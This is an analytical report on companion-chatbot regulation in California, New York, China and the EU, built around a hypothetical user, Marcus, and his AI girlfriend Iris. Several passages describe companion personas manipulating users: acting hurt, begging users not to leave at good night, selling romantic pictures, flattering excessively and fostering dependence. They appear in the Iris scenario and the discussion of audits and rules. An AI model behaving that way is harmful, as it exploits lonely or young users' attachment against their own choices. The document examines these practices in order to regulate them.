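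Some people can't easily find more human company. Fortune (2026) describes a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults talked to an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. Despite the results of her own trials, Dunn sees nothing terrible in turning to a chatbot when badly short of companionship, provided it doesn't replace something better. A city deciding whether to pay for such a programme should therefore compare it with what the same money would buy in visits or weekly phone calls from a volunteer. The comparison is also needed because people who enrol when they are loneliest will often feel somewhat better later anyway.

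## Companion chatbot laws, from California to China

Legislators have regulated companion apps before researchers have worked out whether the apps make people lonelier. California passed a short law, SB 243, in 2025, and by late 2026 New York, China and the European Union also had relevant rules in force. Most of these rules protect children and suicidal users, or try to stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a person.

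### What SB 243 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives adaptive, human-like replies, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. The definition excludes customer-service bots, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that don't form a relationship with their users.

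A legal test based on what a chatbot can do could cover ChatGPT, which most people who use AI for personal purposes choose over a companion app. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that makers of general-purpose chatbots may still not know whether the law applies to them, because it is unclear when repeated conversations become a sustained relationship.

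The law's duties fall on the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. On a site like Character.AI, the operator is the company, not a user who writes a character's description.

An operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial, but only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. It may not run the chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details on its website.

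If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they made and what protocols they use. The number of referrals will be hard to interpret, because operators don't have to report how many users they have. A rise could mean more distress, more users or better detection.

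Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation. The minimum is useful because distress is hard to value in money. But most of what companions do to adults breaches none of these duties, so adults can't sue over it under this law.

### An evening with Iris

Suppose Marcus, a 34-year-old in Fresno, opens a companion app at seven one evening in December 2026. He talks to Iris, a persona who has been his girlfriend for a year. The app's name and advertising make it obvious that Iris is an AI, so the company doesn't have to notify him.

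At 7:30, Iris, a companion chatbot, tells Marcus that it has just come back from a run. At 8:00 it acts hurt because he is having dinner with his brother on Sunday, and at 9:00 it offers him a romantic picture for $5. California's SB 243 doesn't prohibit any of this, though general consumer law could apply if the offer were deceptive. By 10:00 Marcus has been talking for three hours, but he gets no reminder to take a break because he is an adult.

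When Marcus writes that he sometimes wishes he were dead, the company's protocol must refer him to a crisis service. The law doesn't require anyone to read the conversation or check on him later. It is less clear whether the company would be breaking the law if Iris, the chatbot, replied by romanticising death. The law requires a protocol for preventing such replies but doesn't specify what happens if a reasonable protocol fails.

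When Marcus says good night at eleven, Iris begs him to stay, much as the personas in the farewell audit did. SB 243 allows this, and it would also allow the company to replace Iris overnight with a colder version, without warning.

If Marcus were 16 and the company knew, it would have to tell him at the start that Iris was an AI and remind him by ten to take a break. It would also have to guard against explicit images. A written love scene might still be lawful under SB 243 if Iris never directly told him to do anything sexual. If he had entered a false date of birth and the company believed it, he would get none of the protection for minors. The law therefore gives companies a reason not to check users' ages too closely.

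James Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, called the law "basically a Nothing Burger", according to The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. That is too harsh on the suicide protocol, which protects adults as well as children, but it fairly describes what the law does about attachment and manipulation.

### Adam's Law and a six-month gap

Steyer's organisation, Common Sense Media, had backed a stronger bill. California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025) would have barred children from any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or violence or have sexually explicit conversations with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it could amount to a ban for minors, but promised to work on another bill. According to the California Assembly, Common Sense Media and OpenAI then proposed a ballot measure but dropped it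 after child-safety advocates and others criticised it.

Newsom signed the replacement, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who had used ChatGPT and died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported it.

The text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) is far more detailed than SB 243. Unless a parent changes the settings, a child will be able to chat for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day, and will receive no push notifications. Memory of earlier conversations will be off by default for children under 16, and those aged 16 and 17 may have it only with extra safeguards.

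Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a companion from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to have emotions, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. The companion may not discourage breaks or ask for purchases as though the relationship depended on them. These rules address much of what researchers found in companion apps, including the paid pictures on Replika and the pleas to users who tried to leave.

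If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, the statute requires it either to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or to connect the child directly to a crisis line. This is more flexible than the rule Lecher reports, under which operators will have to alert parents. The operator may not notify the parent if doing so risks serious harm to the child, which matters for a teenager whose distress is about their parents.

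SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January 2027, when most Californian laws signed in 2026 begin. Most of the replacement duties don't start until 1 July. This leaves a six-month gap in which neither law would require a companion app to remind a child to take a break or to keep explicit images from them. The suicide protocol continues throughout, and other laws still forbid sexual abuse material. Companies may also keep their existing safeguards voluntarily, since they will soon need stricter ones.

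Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A negligent violation affecting 10,000 children could cost a company up to $50 million. A child or parent can also sue, but without the $1,000 minimum in damages that SB 243 provides. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

Independent safety audits begin by 2029, but companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The exemption probably covers most specialist companion apps, including those whose personas had the worst results in the farewell audit.

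Newsom signed a related law the same day. CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026) describes a ban until 1 January 2031 on making or selling toys that contain companion chatbots.

### New York's notices

New York's law came into force on 5 November 2025, two months before SB 243. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice telling users that they are not communicating with a human. It must appear at the start of an interaction and then at least every three hours, though the opening notice need not appear more than once a day. In New York, Marcus would see one at seven and another by ten. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* confirms that the requirement applies to users of any age.

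Under New York Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), an AI companion must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring the user to a crisis service. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, by seeking an injunction or penalties of up to $15,000 a day. A company that violated the law for a year could owe about $5.5 million, but users it harmed could not sue under the law.

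### China's rules on emotional dependence

China's rules go much further for adults. Five government agencies issued them on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. They apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and communication style to provide continuing emotional interaction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought the draft's impact would depend on whether it covered only companions or nearly all chatbots. The final text excludes work assistants, customer service and similar tools, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction.

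The rules address attachment directly, as City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows. A provider may not aim to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. It also may not pander to users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.

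In China, Marcus would have to register with his age and details such as an emergency contact. He would get a reminder of the time every two hours. If the provider saw signs of excessive dependence, it would have to show him a prominent notice that Iris was an AI. If he were clearly about to harm himself, the provider would have to intervene and call his contact. At 16 he could not have Iris, because providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

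When a user asks to leave through an on-screen control, a voice command or a keyword, the provider must end the service promptly and may not continue the conversation to keep them there. This is the closest any of these laws comes to banning the manipulative farewells that De Freitas and colleagues studied. It isn't certain that "good night" would count as a keyword, though a rule that covered only the exit button would not address this manipulation.

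Fines are small. The maximum is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000 according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Regulators can also order a provider to stop the service, which is the greater threat. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launching a companion, and again once they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

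Several companies withdrew instead. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen began removing characters that users had created before the rules took effect. In August, *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had pulled companion apps, and that some users suspected the government of trying to raise the birth rate.

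The rules do not ban adults from having AI partners, so withdrawal was the companies' decision. A provider can tell whether it has displayed a notice, but it cannot tell exactly when pleasing a user becomes pandering, or whether a chatbot or something else has damaged the user's marriage. A large company that earns most of its money from other products has little reason to risk breaking the rules.

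### Europe's ban on manipulation and Italy's fine

Two prohibitions in the EU's AI Act are relevant to companion chatbots, although the Act has no chapter on them. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation in a similarly harmful way.

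The maximum fine for breaking these prohibitions is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but "significant harm" is a high threshold. A farewell that keeps a user in the chat for another 80 seconds would probably not meet it. A persona that threatens suicide when its user tries to leave might. However, if the model was only imitating a jealous lover in a novel, it could be hard to show that the threat was a purposeful technique.

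The Act's transparency rule requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Like SB 243, it therefore requires little of an app that openly sells AI girlfriends.

The best-documented penalty for a companion app came under an older privacy law. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the maker of Replika, to stop processing Italian users' data, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million. It found that Luka had no valid legal basis for using people's data, had not adequately informed them about that use, and had no way to check ages. None of the breaches concerned users' attachment to the chatbot. The case shows that a regulator can act against a companion app without a special law. It also shows that a measure meant to protect children can hurt adults, since the change Luka made to Replika after the order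 left many users grieving.

### What is in force in December 2026

| Measure | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| New York's companion law | In force since 5 November 2025 |
| California's SB 243 | In force since 1 January 2026, with annual reports from 1 July 2027 |
| California's SB 1119 | Signed, with most duties starting on 1 July 2027 |
| China's measures | In force since 15 July 2026 |
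| EU AI Act, manipulation | In force since 2 February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, transparency for chatbots | In force since 2 August 2026 |

The US federal government has relied on inquiries and proposals. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, began asking several companies about the risks to children who use chatbots as companions. Such an inquiry gathers information and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law, though it can lead to enforcement. In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, a bill that would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to verify users' ages.

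The next table compares the main laws by the behaviour they address. A dash means that the law has no rule aimed at it.

| | California, SB 243 | California, SB 1119 (children only) | New York | China | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attachment | Break reminders for known minors | Time limits, less memory, no romance | Notices that it is not human | No inducing dependence; reminders every two hours | Notice that it is AI, unless obvious |
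| Loss of a companion | – | – | – | Notice before a service closes | – |
| Manipulation | – | No discouraging breaks; no purchases to keep the relationship | – | No emotional manipulation; prompt exit | Banned if significant harm is likely |
| Harm to minors | Suicide protocol; limits on sexual material | Crisis response, age checks, audits | Suicide protocol for all ages | No virtual partners or relatives | No harmful exploitation of age |
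| Prejudice | – | Risk assessment covers unlawful discrimination | – | No promotion of ethnic hatred or discrimination | – |
| Abuse by users | – | – | – | – | – |

The rules on prejudice would not cover most of the prejudice researchers have found. For example, an Asian persona that gives in too easily in arguments would probably break none of these laws, because it doesn't promote hatred or deny any user a service. It would be easier for developers to test for such stereotypes than for a court to define them.

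The empty last row is easier to defend. Nobody has shown that insulting a chatbot makes people crueller to one another, and a law against such insults would punish private speech without an identifiable victim. A company's usage policy is more proportionate, because the harshest penalty is losing an account.

### Whether reminders weaken a bond

These laws most commonly require a notice that the companion is artificial, but few users believe otherwise, even among those who mourned Soulmate.

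The best evidence on disclosure is an experiment by Kleinert and colleagues, in which students felt only modestly less close to an AI partner when told beforehand that it was an AI. Marcus has known for a year that Iris is an AI, so a notice should affect him less than it affected the students.

Participants in the British trial also knew throughout that they were talking to an AI, yet warm versions of it still strengthened their attachment. The trial didn't test repeated notices, so these might still have an effect.

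The reminders are also poorly timed. The participants became attached during conversations of five to ten minutes, and someone who talked to a companion that briefly each day would never reach New York's three-hour reminder. They would see the opening notice every day, but would probably soon stop reading it, as people do with cookie banners.

A reminder could even have the opposite effect. Many Replika users confide in the app because it isn't a person who might judge them or gossip, so reminding them that it isn't human may encourage them to disclose more. A reminder could also hurt users if it interrupted a conversation about a death in the family. Replika users described similar hurt when their personas suddenly changed the subject, though a standard notice from the company may feel less like rejection than a change in the persona.

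Reminders that a chatbot is an AI still have some value. They are easy to provide, and they help if a persona claims to be human or if a child or a confused older person is unsure. A reminder to take a break may work differently, because someone can know that Iris is an AI and still lose track of time.

Researchers could test both by randomly assigning existing users to see no notice, a notice about AI or a suggestion to take a break, then comparing how close they feel to the persona, how long they chat and how they sleep. They could tell a fourth group something its members might not know, such as that the company keeps every conversation and can change the persona at any time. That would give users a practical reason to be careful about what they disclose, even if they still felt just as close to the persona.

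### Time limits, memory and flattery

The evidence for SB 1119's stricter rules for children is stronger for some rules than for others. A limit of two hours a day is unlikely to prevent attachment, since adults in the British trial became attached with only a few minutes of use a day, but it may still protect sleep and homework. The limit will affect a teenager who talks to a companion for five hours a night, but not most children who ask a chatbot for advice.

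Turning off memory may also do less than legislators expect, since it made little difference in the same trial. But children might respond differently, and a companion would have more to remember in a longer relationship. California's text also justifies the rule on the grounds that earlier conversations can weaken a chatbot's safeguards or draw a child back to a dangerous subject.

The rule against excessive flattery has stronger support, from experiments by Cheng and colleagues on advice about quarrels. All the participants were adults, but California's rule protects only children. A flattery rule for adults would be difficult to enforce because companies and courts would have to agree on how much praise something like a poem deserves. Regulators could more easily require companies to publish how often their models side with users whom other people judge to be in the wrong.

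### Free speech and adult choice

In the United States, free speech is the most serious legal obstacle to such rules. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to children, and a romance with a fictional character is arguably expression too. SB 1119's rules on romance, praise and claims of emotion all concern what a companion writes, so a company could argue that they restrict a story because of its content.

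The rules on notifications, session length and purchases are probably safer from legal challenge, because they govern how the product works. The judge in Megan Garcia's case similarly distinguished defects in Character.AI's design from the ideas its characters expressed. A notice that a chatbot is artificial should also be fairly safe, since American courts allow states to require businesses to disclose plain facts. The warning that companions "may not be suitable for some minors" is more open to challenge because it is more of an opinion.

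China's rules raise a graver concern about speech. The article that prohibits emotional manipulation also prohibits content that harms the nation's honour or departs from "socialist core values". A provider that monitors intimate conversations for signs of dependence can also monitor them for political dissent. Other countries can copy the rule on leaving a conversation without copying these political controls.

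Adults may also object that their relationships are nobody else's business, that enjoying a jealous persona harms nobody, and that legislators don't limit how many romance novels people read. This is a good argument against prohibiting emotional dependence among adults, especially since trials of companion use have not found large harms over a few weeks. It is much less convincing against a rule that companions must accept a goodbye, because a company that breaks this rule is overriding the user's own choice to leave.

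SB 1119 could affect adults indirectly. An operator that doesn't want to determine users' ages may apply the children's protections to everyone. Marcus would then lose his romance with Iris, and couldn't chat for more than an hour at a time unless the company actually knew he was an adult. He could switch to another app, but might not be able to transfer Iris to it.

### Lonely users and age checks

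People who depend on a companion chatbot suffer much of the harm when a law leads a company to withdraw it. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, who cried for days after losing her AI boyfriend. Zhang (2026) argues in *China’s crackdown on AI companions won’t fill the emotional void* that policymakers should also find ways to support people who seek comfort from AI.

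It is unclear how much support these people lose. The trials of companion use found brief relief from loneliness but no benefit after two or three weeks, so a ban might not leave most users lonelier in the long run. But most people in those trials didn't depend on chatbots, so the trials can't show what happens to somebody who loses a chatbot partner of two years. China's measures encourage companionship for the elderly, so its government evidently sees some benefit.

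Age checks create a privacy problem, because a company can't treat children differently without finding out which users are children. Asking everyone for an identity document would create a record linking people's names to their sexual roleplay. California's approach is less intrusive because the phone's operating system or app store sends the app an age bracket, so the app doesn't need to see a passport or a date of birth. The age bracket will be wrong when a child borrows a parent's phone or uses an account set up with a false age, but this approach should still identify more children than a checkbox that anyone can tick.

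SB 1119 also requires operators that have alerted a parent, or that know a child has died or seriously harmed themselves, to keep conversations indicating serious self-harm or a risk of it for at least three years. These records could help a family prove what a chatbot wrote. They are also among the most sensitive records a company could hold, and the dispute over users' chats in Character.AI's bankruptcy shows that a company's privacy promises can become uncertain when it runs short of money. The law prohibits selling children's personal information, but it would be safer for an independent body to hold the records and release them only to the family or a court.

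### Two rules for adults

Adults in California could benefit from two rules that China already has. One requires chatbot providers to let people leave. An American version could apply whenever a user clearly says goodbye, unless the user seems suicidal, and inspectors could enforce it by repeating the farewell audit.

The other is notice before a service closes. China's version sets no minimum period, and a provider that cannot give notice in advance may instead announce the closure promptly. It also covers only closures, so it would not have helped Replika's users in 2023 or the people who found GPT-4o replaced by GPT-5. A better rule would require several weeks' notice of any change that substantially alters a persona, a statement of whether the change is permanent, and a way to export chats. Urgent safety fixes would need an exception.

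Neither rule stops an adult from having a companion or restricts what the companion may say while the user wants to talk. California could adopt both without deciding whether Marcus should have Iris as a girlfriend.
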